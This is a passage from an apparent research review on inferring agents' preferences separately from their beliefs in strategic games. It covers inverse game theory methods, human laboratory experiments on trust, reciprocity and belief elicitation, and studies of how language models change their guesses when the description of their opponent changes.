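- The proposer's own utility is *U* = *w*₁*g* + *w*₂*h*. A positive *w*₂ means that the proposer likes the responder to gain.
- The utility that the proposer attributes to the responder is *V* = *v*₁*h* + *v*₂*g*. A negative *v*₂ means that the proposer thinks the responder dislikes seeing it gain.

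The proposer's believed probability of acceptance is

*P* = *e*^*V* / (*e*^*V* + 1 + *e*^*z*).

The 1 represents declining everything, which has a utility of zero, and *z* is the utility the proposer imagines the outside offer has for the responder. The expected utility of an offer is *U* × *P*, and the proposer chooses among offers by the logit rule. The full model allows several types of proposer, each of which may believe there are several types of responder.

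The formula has no separate term for choice precision, so a proposer with doubled weights is indistinguishable from one with doubled precision. The ratio of *w*₂ to *w*₁ still measures how much the proposer cares about the responder's gain relative to its own.

### Why the two sets of weights are identifiable

Ficici and Pfeffer prove that no two sets of weights produce the same behaviour over all possible offers. Their proof starts with an offer that has a single feature, *x*. The proposer gives it a weight of *w* and believes that the responder gives it a weight of *v*, and both weights are positive. The expected utility of the offer is then

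*wx* / (1 + *e*^(−*vx*)(1 + *e*^*z*)).

1. As *x* grows, the believed probability of acceptance approaches 1 and the expected utility approaches a straight line with slope *w*. Proposers who behave identically must therefore have the same *w*.
2. Once *w* is known, dividing the expected utility by *wx* gives the believed probability of acceptance. The logarithm of the odds against acceptance is ln(1 + *e*^*z*) − *vx*. This is another straight line, whose slope gives *v* and whose height gives *z*.
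3. If offers have several features and two sets of weights differ on one of them, an offer that is zero on all the others will reveal the difference.

Choices normally reveal only differences in expected utility. Here they also reveal its level, because the proposer can always leave the chips as they are, an option with zero utility.

When an offer is very attractive, the proposer is sure that the responder will accept, so only the proposer's own preferences matter, as in a dictator game. Less attractive offers then reveal the proposer's beliefs.

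The argument requires offers that can grow without limit, but a real board has a limited number of chips and points. Suppose one proposer has *w* = 1, *v* = 0.4 and *e*^*z* = 2, and another has *w* = 0.625, *v* = 0.5 and *e*^*z* = 0.5. The first wants the gains more but is more pessimistic about the responder. It estimates a 0.33 probability that the responder would accept an offer of *x* = 1, while the second estimates 0.52.

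| Choice | Keen pessimist | Less keen optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Offers *x* = 1 instead of no trade | 58% | 58% |
| Offers *x* = 2 instead of no trade | 70% | 69% |
| Offers *x* = 10 instead of *x* = 9 | 76% | 66% |

An experimenter who could test only small offers would need thousands of choices to distinguish these proposers, and a slight error in the model's form could outweigh the difference between them.

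The proof also assumes that utility is linear and that the believed chance of acceptance follows the logistic formula. Separating utility from beliefs depends on these mathematical forms because the responder's gain affects both, and an exclusion restriction would require a variable that affects only beliefs. The separation fails if *v* is zero, because a proposer who thinks the responder ignores the offer's terms never becomes sure of acceptance. The proof covers one type of proposer at a time, and Ficici and Pfeffer acknowledge that different mixtures of types might behave identically. They also note that their model leaves out risk aversion, which may lead a proposer to make generous offers.

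### What the proposers believed

Ficici and Pfeffer recruited 69 people to play up to 15 rounds each with anonymous partners, and fitted their models to 536 proposals. They compared four hypotheses about the proposers' beliefs with a model that included no beliefs about the responder and with random choice. The scores below measure error on proposals not used in the fitting, so lower is better.

| Assumption about the proposer's beliefs | Average negative log-likelihood |
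|---|---|
| May be wrong, and may differ between types of proposer | 4.070 |
| May be wrong, but all proposers share them | 4.080 |
| Correct, as estimated from responders' actual decisions | 4.087 |
| No beliefs about the responder | 4.422 |
| The responder has the same preferences as the proposer | 4.499 |
| Random choice | 5.011 |

Adding correct beliefs about the responder raised the probability that the model assigned to a typical actual offer by about 40%. Allowing those beliefs to be wrong raised it by less than a further 2%, and this improvement was only suggestive (*p* = 0.07). On one other measure, the model with correct beliefs did slightly better than the model that allowed wrong ones. The study is therefore good evidence that proposers took the responder into account, but weak evidence that they misjudged responders. A model in which proposers expected others to be like themselves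 did worse than one in which they had no beliefs about the responder.

The best-fitting model suggests that individual errors may have been larger than the averages show. About 67% of responders were of a type that cared mainly about its own gain. The others cared much less about their own gain and more about preventing the proposer from gaining. In a representative fit, about 74% of proposers acted as if the two types were almost equally common, and the rest as if 97% of responders were of the first type. These errors partly cancel, so the average belief was that about 62% of responders were of the first type. Ficici and Pfeffer report the weights for beliefs but not the proposers' own *w*₁ and *w*₂, so their results do not show how much of the proposers' behaviour came from generosity.

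### Inferring utilities from an equilibrium

Inverse game theory methods infer players' utilities from behaviour assumed to be in or near equilibrium. Most have no separate parameters for beliefs.

Waugh and colleagues base their method on regret, the amount a player could have gained by acting differently while the others' behaviour stayed the same. They assume that players prefer low regret but may not achieve it. The players' utilities are unknown but depend linearly on known features, such as travel time and fuel use. The predicted behaviour must have no more regret than the observed behaviour under every possible set of weights on these features. The method selects the most random prediction that meets this condition.

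The method produces one forecast of behaviour rather than one utility function. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) presented the original version as a way to recover a reward function as well, but the later version focuses on prediction. Regret depends on what the other players actually do, so the method cannot represent a player who misjudges them.

Waugh and colleagues tested the regret method on six hotel chains' decisions to open or close hotels in 40 Texas counties. Compared with a forecast based only on how often each outcome occurred, a single-agent method reduced prediction error by 4.3% and the regret method reduced it by 6.3%. The two methods were about equally good at predicting whether any chain would act, but the regret method was better at predicting which chain would, and competition between chains matters most for that prediction.

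Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, look for all the utilities that could explain an observed equilibrium. They use correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal, such as a traffic light, may coordinate the players, and no player can gain by changing its behavior alone. This assumes that players' expectations match how the others behave. Each action a player could have taken but did not gives a linear inequality, and together the inequalities define a set of possible utilities. Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude the trivial answer of zero utility by requiring each player's utility parameters to sum to 1. Choosing one answer from the set requires another criterion, such as a preference for simple utilities.

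In the joint project, if both parties always join, the inequality is 8(1 + *a*) ≥ 5, where *a* is the weight on the other party's payoff, so any weight of at least −0.375 fits. If both always stay out, every weight fits, because nobody gains by joining alone. Observing more games can shrink the set of weights that fit. If both parties still join when joint success gives each of them only 4, the weight must be at least 0.25.

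Kuleshov and Schrijvers show that an algorithm can find suitable utilities efficiently in many kinds of game if the analyst knows the game's structure, such as which players affect one another. If the analyst must also infer the structure, the problem is NP-hard in general, so it probably has no fast general solution.

The set of possible utilities can be too large to be useful. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) uses the example of the stag hunt, in which two players do well if both hunt stag, but each can hunt hare alone. If both hunt stag, an analyst learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. The other payoffs could be anything, so the inferred rewards may describe a game with quite different equilibria.

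Freihaut and Ramponi propose studying games in which players get a bonus for randomising (entropy regularisation). The players then make logit choices, so exact choice frequencies give equations instead of inequalities. Entropy regularisation can also ensure that a game has only one equilibrium, but not always. The joint project, for example, has three quantal response equilibria when both players have a precision of 1.

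*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) infers payoffs from players' choices in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The games it studies always have a single equilibrium. The method assumes that players respond to each other's actual choice frequencies, that the analyst knows their precision, and that payoffs depend linearly on *d* unknown numbers. If the players have *m* and *n* actions, their choice frequencies give *m* + *n* − 2 equations. These equations determine the payoffs uniquely if and only if *d* of them are independent. Otherwise, the method returns a set of possible payoffs.

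When each player has three actions, the players' choices give four equations, but an unrestricted payoff table has nine entries. Exact results therefore require considerable prior knowledge of the payoffs. The zero-sum assumption also excludes most of the social preferences an evaluator would want to measure, because it makes the players' interests exactly opposed.

An agent's precision is usually unknown. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) show in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that a precise agent playing for low stakes can behave exactly like an erratic agent playing for high stakes. They resolve this by fixing the overall size of the payoff parameters. If the analyst chooses the wrong size, the estimated precision will be wrong, but the ratios between the payoff parameters will be unaffected, so the analyst can still measure how much the agent cares about one thing relative to another.

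Some methods recover a single reward for each agent from complex behaviour. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) presents one such method. In experiments, the rewards it recovered correlated highly with the true ones, but the method relies on an equilibrium in which players make noisy best responses to one another.

### Inferring rewards without equilibrium

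Wu and colleagues replace the equilibrium assumption with a model of how agents learn about each other. They first specify several profiles, each a set of goals a teammate might have. The method then calculates how each agent's beliefs about its teammates' profiles would change as it watched them act. Finally, it infers each agent's reward by finding which goals would make that agent's actions sensible, given those changing beliefs.

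In a simulated search-and-rescue task, this method could recover the true rewards even when the agents did not initially know each other's goals. The estimates were similar to the true rewards when the profiles were close to the teammates' real goals, but failed to converge when the set included profiles with opposite goals. The method therefore separates preferences from beliefs only if the evaluator can specify roughly what the agents thought their teammates might want.

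Another approach lets agents differ in how far they reason about others, as in level-k models. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) infers each agent's reasoning level along with its reward and applies the method to driving data.

### What opponent modelling can contribute

An agent uses opponent modelling to predict what another party will do and choose a good response. The model need not explain the other party's preferences. A buyer who knows that a supplier rejects 30% of low bids can plan for this without knowing why. The evaluator instead wants to infer the values of the agent that is responding to the opponent.

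Opponent models can still help. Suppose the records of an ultimatum game show that responders accept 2 units out of 10 with probability 0.9, and a proposer who has learned this from the records still offers 5. If the proposer's utility is its own payoff minus a weight times the gap between the payoffs, that weight must be above 0.41. An evaluator needs to know something about the proposer's beliefs to draw this conclusion. If the proposer never saw the records, the conclusion does not follow, because the opponent model then describes the responders but not what the proposer expects of them.

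The evaluator can address this by reconstructing what the agent could have learned, as Wu and colleagues do. The evaluator can also infer the agent's model of its opponents. Abels and colleagues cite 2026 work by Xu and others that used language models' choices in games to infer what the models assumed about their opponents' reasoning. Another option is to test the agent against an opponent model, changing the opponent's behaviour while keeping the payoffs fixed.

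### Why simplicity is not enough

All these methods assume something about how an agent turns its preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an analyst could avoid such assumptions by choosing the simplest explanation of the agent's behaviour. They divide an explanation into a reward function and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward into actions, including all of the agent's biases and mistakes. They show that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner will connect the two. Unlike ordinary ambiguity about rewards, this ambiguity remains when the analyst observes the agent in more situations.

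Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. They identify three explanations that are almost as short as the shortest possible description of the behaviour. In the first, the agent wants nothing and its planner produces the observed actions regardless. In the second, the agent wants to do exactly what it does. In the third, it wants to avoid doing what it does and always fails.

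They also show that reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little complexity. In the joint project, an agent with the opposite preferences that consistently picks the option it likes less behaves exactly like the original agent. Changing its payoffs in private would not reveal the difference. The earlier calculations exclude this agent only because they assume choice precision is positive and agents prefer more money to less.

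Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanation most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the three short ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is. They present this as a conjecture and cite supporting evidence, such as cultural differences in how people explain the same behaviour. The conjecture may apply less to an artificial agent with fewer or simpler biases, but the argument about reversed preferences applies to any agent.

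They consider counting running time as well as program length, but suitably written versions of the short explanations also run quickly. They also consider limiting the complexity of the reward or the planner alone, which does not help because each of the three explanations has at least one very simple part. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude those three, but an analyst could construct others that divide the complexity evenly and are no more reasonable.

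A more serious objection is that people routinely infer each other's preferences and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They think a few such assumptions might be enough to infer the rest from data. They consider one existing method promising, which starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit an agent's systematic mistakes. Abels and colleagues' Preference-Behavior Model also restricts the kinds of decision error an agent can make.

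One of their examples is a case of strategic confounding. Alice has a very strong poker hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, and two exactly opposite preferences could explain her choice. She may want to win money and think Bob is unlikely to have those cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has them.

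Observing Alice when she knows Bob's cards would normally show whether she wants money or wants Bob to win, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this inference relies on assumptions about her rationality. They suggest examining the procedure that produces her decision. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is high, she seems to want money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when the chance is low, she seems to want Bob to win. This works only if the analyst has correctly identified which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning.

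## Laboratory experiments with people

An experimenter who cannot inspect how a person makes a decision can still change the game and see whether the decision changes. Economists have done this by removing the other player's move, and by having people choose a response to each move the other player might make. They have also asked people what they expect the other player to do.

### Taking away the other player's move

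The simplest experiment of this kind compares offers in the ultimatum and dictator games. Forsythe and colleagues ran both games with and without real money. With real money, the difference between the games persisted when they doubled the sum. Results with paid players were also similar when the experimenters repeated the games, but results with unpaid players changed in the ultimatum game, where beliefs about the other player matter.

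In the investment game, often called the trust game, neither player's choice is enough to identify their motive. Each player starts with $10. The first mover can send any whole number of dollars to the second mover, the experimenter triples the amount, and the second mover can send some back. A first mover may send money out of generosity or because they expect to profit. A second mover may return money because they dislike having so much more than the first mover, or because they want to repay a kindness.

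Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, compared the investment game with two others, using different students in each. In one, the second mover could not return anything, so the first mover had no reason to send money except concern for the other player. In the other, players started with the amounts that pairs in the investment game had held after the first move. The first mover had made no choice, so the second mover had no favor to repay.

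| Game | Pairs | Average sent | Average returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment game | 32 | $5.97 | $4.94 |
| Second mover cannot return money | 30 | $3.63 | – |
| First mover makes no choice | 32 | – | $2.06 |

By subtraction, about 39% of the money sent depended on the chance of getting some back, and about 58% of the money returned was repayment for the first mover's generosity. The evidence for the first effect is stronger, because the difference in the amounts sent was significant in all three of Cox's tests (*p* = 0.01). For the amounts returned, the same tests gave *p*-values of 0.018, 0.061 and 0.219.

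Later experiments fit this pattern. In *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020) recruited people through an online marketplace for small jobs and found trust but not reciprocity. In *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026) got the same result with Americans recruited through Prolific, another online service. First movers again sent less when they could get nothing back, but second movers did not return significantly less when the first mover had made no choice.

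Subtracting one game from another has limits. Ashraf et al. (2006) note in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that Cox compared different people, so the differences describe groups rather than any one person's motives. Even with the same people, the subtraction can fail. Four of the 30 first movers who could get nothing back still sent all $10. Someone that generous could not send more in the investment game however much they trusted the other player, so the subtraction would show no trust.

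It also assumes that people have the same preferences in each game. One of Cox's referees suggested that the games might bring different fairness norms to mind. In *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, Detemple (2024) asked people how they perceived these two games. Their perceptions of the same game differed substantially and also depended on the order in which they played the games.

### Asking for a response to every possible move

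With the strategy method, players say in advance what they would do after each move the other side could make. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) used it in a game with groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 to each member, so contributing a token cost the contributor 0.6 but paid the group 1.6 in total.

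Each of 44 students first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table showing what they would contribute for every average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. For one randomly selected member of each group, the table determined the actual contribution, so the answers had real consequences. About half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30% gave nothing, regardless of what the others did.

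A pessimistic conditional cooperator may also give nothing as an ordinary contribution, but the table distinguishes the two types without a measure of their beliefs. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments*, combined such tables with stated beliefs to study why contributions fall as people play more rounds. They attributed the decline mainly to many people's wish to give somewhat less than others, not to changing beliefs.

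In the strategy method, people say how they would respond to each move another player could make, before they know the actual move. They might respond differently to a real move, but in most of the studies surveyed by Brandts and Charness, people behaved similarly with and without the method (cited in Gill and Rosokha, 2026, *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*).

A bigger worry is that some people may not understand the game. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016), people played a game of this kind with computers. Contributing to a computer's earnings benefits nobody, but the players still divided into the same types, including conditional cooperators. Those who misunderstood how to maximise their income also tended to cooperate more. Some apparent conditional cooperation may therefore result from misunderstanding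 the game.

A computer that follows a known rule also removes uncertainty about the opponent. But if no one receives the computer's winnings, the player has no one to be generous to, so the design can test only whether people can best-respond. To test generosity, an experimenter can let a random device choose the other party's move while a person still receives the money.

### Asking people what they expect

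Belief elicitation directly measures what a player expects. Experimenters often pay for accuracy with a scoring rule, a formula that rewards people for reporting their true probabilities. In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (Nyarko and Schotter, 2002), each player stated the probability *r* that the opponent would choose Red instead of Green. The player then earned 10 − 10(1 − *r*)² cents if the opponent chose Red and 10 − 10*r*² cents if the opponent chose Green.

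Someone who believes that the probability of Red is 0.7 can expect 7.9 cents from reporting 0.7, but only 7 cents from reporting certainty. Honest reporting maximises the expected payment, but small errors cost very little, with a report of 0.6 losing only a tenth of a cent. A report of 0.5 guarantees 7.5 cents, which could appeal to someone who dislikes risk, although Nyarko and Schotter saw little sign of this. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, instead paid people in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, which allows for attitudes to risk.

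In Nyarko and Schotter's main experiment, 28 students played the same game 60 times against a fixed opponent. The two players' payoffs always added up to 8, so simple altruism is irrelevant. A player who adds half the opponent's payoff to their own still ranks the outcomes as a selfish player does. The students chose the best response to their stated beliefs about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice.

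Nyarko and Schotter also checked what an analyst would have concluded without asking about beliefs. Analysts often assume that people form beliefs by averaging the opponent's past moves, with a weight that determines how quickly older moves lose influence. The weights that best matched the students' stated beliefs were around 1, which counts all past moves equally, although the match was poor. An analyst with only the students' choices would have estimated weights averaging about zero, as if only the latest move mattered.

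Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, found less consistency between beliefs and choices. Their subjects played 14 different games with three options per player. On average, they failed to best-respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half the games, and random errors in choice did not fully explain this. The stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than the choices, which suggests that people saw the games differently when predicting than when choosing.

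Social preferences could explain some of these failures, because a choice that sacrifices money may be the best response for someone who cares about the other player. Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, tested this by measuring players' preferences and beliefs. For each of eight games, 100 players ranked the possible pairs of payoffs, estimated how many of ten opponents would choose each option, and then made their own choice with those answers still on the screen.

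The share of choices that were best responses was 54% when judged by the player's own payoffs and only slightly higher, 57%, when judged by the player's ranking of the outcomes. Among players whose rankings showed a dislike of inequality, the share rose from 54% to 61%, so the rankings did capture something relevant. A ranking does not show how much better one outcome is than another, which expected utility also depends on. But many of the remaining failures look like ordinary errors, because players made them less often when the resulting loss was larger.

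| Experiment | Options per player | Best responses to stated beliefs | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 33% |
| Alempaki and colleagues, using own payoffs | 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Alempaki and colleagues, using rankings | 3 | 57% | 33% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 25% |

Wolff and Folli propose that people often have no single belief to report. In their experiment, 55 people repeatedly chose one of four boxes and won €7 if a randomly selected participant in an earlier experiment had chosen a different one. Before choosing, they saw between 0 and 360 of the earlier participants' choices. More information did not make them best-respond more often overall.

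Wolff and Folli explain this with a model in which a person considers a range of possible probabilities and draws one from it whenever they need a belief. The person may then use one probability to make a choice and report a different one moments later. Information that contradicts a person's first impression can widen the range and make this mismatch more likely. In a follow-up experiment, they asked people for the same belief twice, seven seconds apart, with no new information in between, and people often gave different answers. A choice that conflicts with a stated belief is therefore weak evidence of a hidden preference.

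### When asking changes play

Asking for beliefs might make people think about opponents they would otherwise ignore. Rutstrom and Wilcox, in *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, tested this in a repeated game in which one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match. Asking people for their beliefs and paying for accuracy with a scoring rule changed how they played, but only in the early rounds and only for players whose payoffs were strongly asymmetric. Asking people which move they expected, without paying for accuracy, had no such effect.

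Other experiments found little or no change. Nyarko and Schotter compared their main experiment with one that did not ask for beliefs and concluded that behaviour was essentially the same, although one of their tests found a difference (*p* = 0.0145). The effects in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's games were mostly insignificant. Alempaki and colleagues found no overall difference between players who completed the ranking and belief tasks and 94 others who only made choices.

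An experimenter can keep questions about beliefs from influencing the first choice by asking them afterwards, without warning, as Gill and Rosokha did. But people may then report a belief that justifies what they have just done. Nyarko and Schotter considered a similar possibility, that people choose by some other rule and state beliefs to match. Agreement between a choice and a belief stated afterwards therefore does not by itself show that the belief caused the choice.

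### Beliefs about strategies in repeated games

In a repeated game, each player has to predict how the other will respond over many rounds. Gill and Rosokha had 394 students play 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a randomly assigned partner. After every round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing. At the start of each game, players chose one of ten strategies, such as always defecting or "Grim", which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for good. In the first and last games, they also estimated how common each strategy was among the other players.

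Mutual defection paid each player 25 per round. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator 12. Mutual cooperation paid 32, 40 or 48, depending on the group. Suppose a selfish player thinks that each partner either plays Grim or always defects. When mutual cooperation pays 32, playing Grim is better than always defecting only if the player believes more than 81% of partners play Grim. When it pays 48, just over 16% is enough. A selfish player may therefore defect at 32 and cooperate at 48, which makes these choices poor evidence of hostility or kindness.

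Gill and Rosokha used the stated beliefs to identify level-k reasoning, assuming that level-0 players choose at random. A level-1 player therefore expects all ten strategies to be equally common, and a level-2 player expects others to play a level-1 player's best responses. These levels often can't be distinguished from choices alone. When mutual cooperation pays 32, always defecting is a best response both for a level-1 player and for one who expects everybody else to defect. One student who always defected expected everybody else to defect, and Gill and Rosokha classified that student as level-2. Another expected half the others to always defect and half to punish each defection with two of their own, which fitted neither level.

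Real beliefs and choices rarely match a model exactly, so Gill and Rosokha allowed small departures, measured by how much payoff a student would lose by making them. They chose the tolerance that placed the most students in exactly one level, because too little would exclude nearly everyone and too much would make the two levels indistinguishable. This tolerance was about 11% of the payoff in the first game and 12% in the last.

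| Classification | First game | 25th game |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level-2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Consistent with both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Consistent with neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Students moved towards level-2 reasoning with experience, and those who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to be level-2. But even with data on beliefs, about 60% or more of the students fitted both levels or neither.

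Gill and Rosokha assigned students who fitted both levels to the closer one. With this assignment, 84% of level-2 players in the first game always defected if mutual cooperation paid 32, while none chose a strategy that began with defection if it paid 48. So people who reason the same way can look ruthless or friendly depending on the payoffs. The method does not measure social preferences, because Gill and Rosokha judged each choice by the player's own expected earnings. An altruist who gave up a lot of money to cooperate would count as fitting neither level.

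### When preferences depend on beliefs

All these methods treat preferences and beliefs as separate, but the two can be related within a person. In *Preferences and Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2009) had the same people play both roles in a game where one player moves first and the other responds. People's beliefs about how often second movers would cooperate were biased towards their own choices in that role. An analyst who assumed that cooperative and selfish people had the same expectations would therefore mistake some of the effect of optimism for an effect of preferences. To remove this source of error, Blanco and colleagues told first movers the true cooperation rate. People's own second moves still helped to predict their first moves, so preferences seem to have had a direct effect too.

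Preferences are harder to separate from beliefs when people reciprocate. A reciprocal person wants to help those who mean well and may want to harm those who do not, so their concern for another party depends partly on what they believe about that party's intentions. Experimenters therefore could not find an underlying level of concern by learning that belief and removing its effect.

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, gave this idea a mathematical form. A player's utility is their own payoff plus

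(the other's believed kindness) × (1 + the player's own kindness).

A player's kindness depends on what they give the other player compared with what they could have given. In a prisoner's dilemma, kindness is ½ for choosing to cooperate, −½ for choosing to defect and 0 for a player who has no choice. Suppose each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0.5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.25 and the cooperator gets 0.

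| Belief about the other party | Utility of cooperating | Utility of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Will choose to cooperate | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| Will cooperate because it has no choice | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Will choose to defect | −0.75 | 0.25 |

In the first two rows, the player is equally sure that the other party will cooperate and the money at stake is the same, yet the player cooperates in one row and defects in the other. A preference defined only over what each party receives cannot explain both choices. The size of the payoffs also matters. If they were all four times as large, the player would defect even against someone who chose to cooperate (5.25 versus 4.75).

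In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), Charness and Rabin describe a player who gives some weight to another person's payoff and reduces that weight if the person has misbehaved. The size of the reduction can be stable even though the weight is not, so experimenters can still measure the player's preferences by looking for the reduction instead. To estimate it, they have to vary the other person's responsibility for an outcome while keeping the outcome the same.

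Cox's game in which the first mover had no choice separates reactions to kindness from preferences about payoffs. Blount's 1995 experiment, which Cox describes, does the same for unkindness. People rejected ultimatum offers less often when a random process had made the offer than when the proposer had chosen it. The payoffs were the same either way, so a fixed dislike of being behind cannot explain the difference. This complicates the earlier inference about a responder who turns down 2 units out of 10, because that person may care little about being behind and simply want to punish the proposer.

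Reciprocity in this sense differs from cooperating only to secure future cooperation. A selfish player may return every favour in a repeated game to keep a profitable relationship going. In the version of Gill and Rosokha's game where mutual cooperation earns each player 48 per round, a selfish player facing Grim can expect a total of 192 from cooperating and 125 from always defecting. If the game lasted only one round, the same player would defect, earning 50 instead of 48.

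Cox's second movers made the last move in a game they played only once. He kept their identities secret from the other players and the experimenters, so they could not return money to earn later favours or a good reputation. They might still have returned money out of altruism or a dislike of inequality, so Cox also needed the game in which the first mover had made no choice.

| When a player helps someone | Future gain could explain it | Altruism or inequality aversion could explain it | Reciprocity could explain it |
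|---|---|---|---|
| During a repeated game, after the other has helped | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| As the last move in an anonymous one-shot game, after the other has helped | No | Yes | Yes |
| In the same position, but the other had no choice | No | Yes | No |

The last round of a repeated game is less informative when both players move at the same time. A selfish player will defect because no rounds remain in which cooperation could be rewarded, but a reciprocal player will also defect if they expect the other to do so. An experimenter can tell the two apart by letting one player move first in that round and asking the other, through the strategy method, how they would respond to cooperation. The selfish player will still defect, whereas a sufficiently reciprocal player will cooperate.

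## Language-model experiments that change the opponent

A researcher can run the same language model through the same game thousands of times, with no memory of earlier runs, and change only the information the model gets about its opponent. The resulting differences in the model's choices show how much they depend on the opponent, and how wrong an evaluator could be to treat its choices against one kind of opponent as its values.

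### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In this game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins. If level-0 players pick at random, their guesses average 50, so a level-1 player picks about 33, a level-2 player about 22 and a level-3 player about 15. With further steps, the guesses approach the equilibrium of zero, but a higher guess usually does better when the others stop after a step or two. The best guess therefore depends on what a player expects the others to guess, and a player who only wants to win has no reason to be generous.

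In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) gave the game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompt described the opponents as humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you", and each model answered each version 50 times. Twenty-one models guessed significantly lower against other AIs than against humans, and no higher against AIs like themselves. Their typical median guess was 20 against humans and zero against both kinds of AI. The table gives medians for some individual models.

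| Model | Against humans | Against other AIs | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Across the 21 models, medians averaged 15.6 points lower against other AIs than against humans. This effect was very large, with a Cohen's *d* (here the average gap divided by how much the gap varied between models) of 2.58. Changing "other AI models" to "AI models like you" lowered medians by only another 1.15 points (*d* = 0.65).

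Kim defines self-awareness as the ability to reason differently about different types of opponent, and concludes that these 21 models are self-aware and regard themselves as more rational than other AIs and humans. A simpler explanation is that the models expect AIs to guess lower than people do. The 15.6-point gap is between the models' guesses against humans and their guesses against other AIs, so a model could produce it without any view of itself.

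People make the same adjustment. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played in groups of three, and their guesses averaged 29 against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude (*p* = 0.004). Students who chose zero against the models cited the models' reasoning ability and, unexpectedly, their tendency to cooperate. These students were reasoning about a different kind of opponent rather than recognising themselves in it. They also overestimated the models, both of which guessed 50. By contrast, a guess of about 20 against people is sensible, since two-thirds of the students' average of 29 is about 19.

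The third prompt is a better test of self-awareness, but "like you" also gives information about the opponents' ability. "Other AI models" could include weak ones, so a capable model should guess lower when it learns that its opponents are as capable as it is, just as it would for any equally capable opponent. The median did not change for 13 of the 21 models, in 12 cases because it was already zero. Kim acknowledges this floor and that the exact wording may have influenced the results.

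The classification also depends on small differences. Gemini 2.0 Flash guessed significantly lower against other AIs than against humans, but Kim classed it as lacking self-awareness because its median guess was half a point higher against models like itself than against other AIs. A model that responded identically to both AI prompts could still count as self-aware.

The experiment is better evidence about strategic confounding. Changing a few words in the description of the opponents greatly shifted most models' guesses, even though the payoffs stayed the same. In a game where a low number looked greedy and a high one looked kind, an evaluator could have reported two different sets of values for the same model.

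### Opponents that reason to different depths

A label such as "human" leaves the model to work out what its opponent will do. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead used computer opponents programmed to reason in particular ways. Mentalization means inferring what others believe and intend. The study compared 251 people with 2,099 model agents, which were repeated runs of DeepSeek, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The large number of runs makes the estimates for these models more precise but does not add variety among models.

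One of the games was the inspection game, in which an employee chooses to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when it does not. Over 150 rounds, the employer tracked the employee's choices and accounted for how its own choices influenced them. Three of the models also played with a prompt to predict the employer's choice first.

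Sohail and colleagues then compared three strategies as explanations of each player's choices. A reinforcement learner repeats actions that have been rewarded and has no model of the opponent. In fictitious play, a player estimates how often the opponent takes each action and chooses the best response. In influence play, the player also anticipates how its own choices will change the opponent's.

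| Player | Rounds spent working | Average payoff per round | Best-fitting strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | 0.545 | Influence play |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 0.533 | Influence play |
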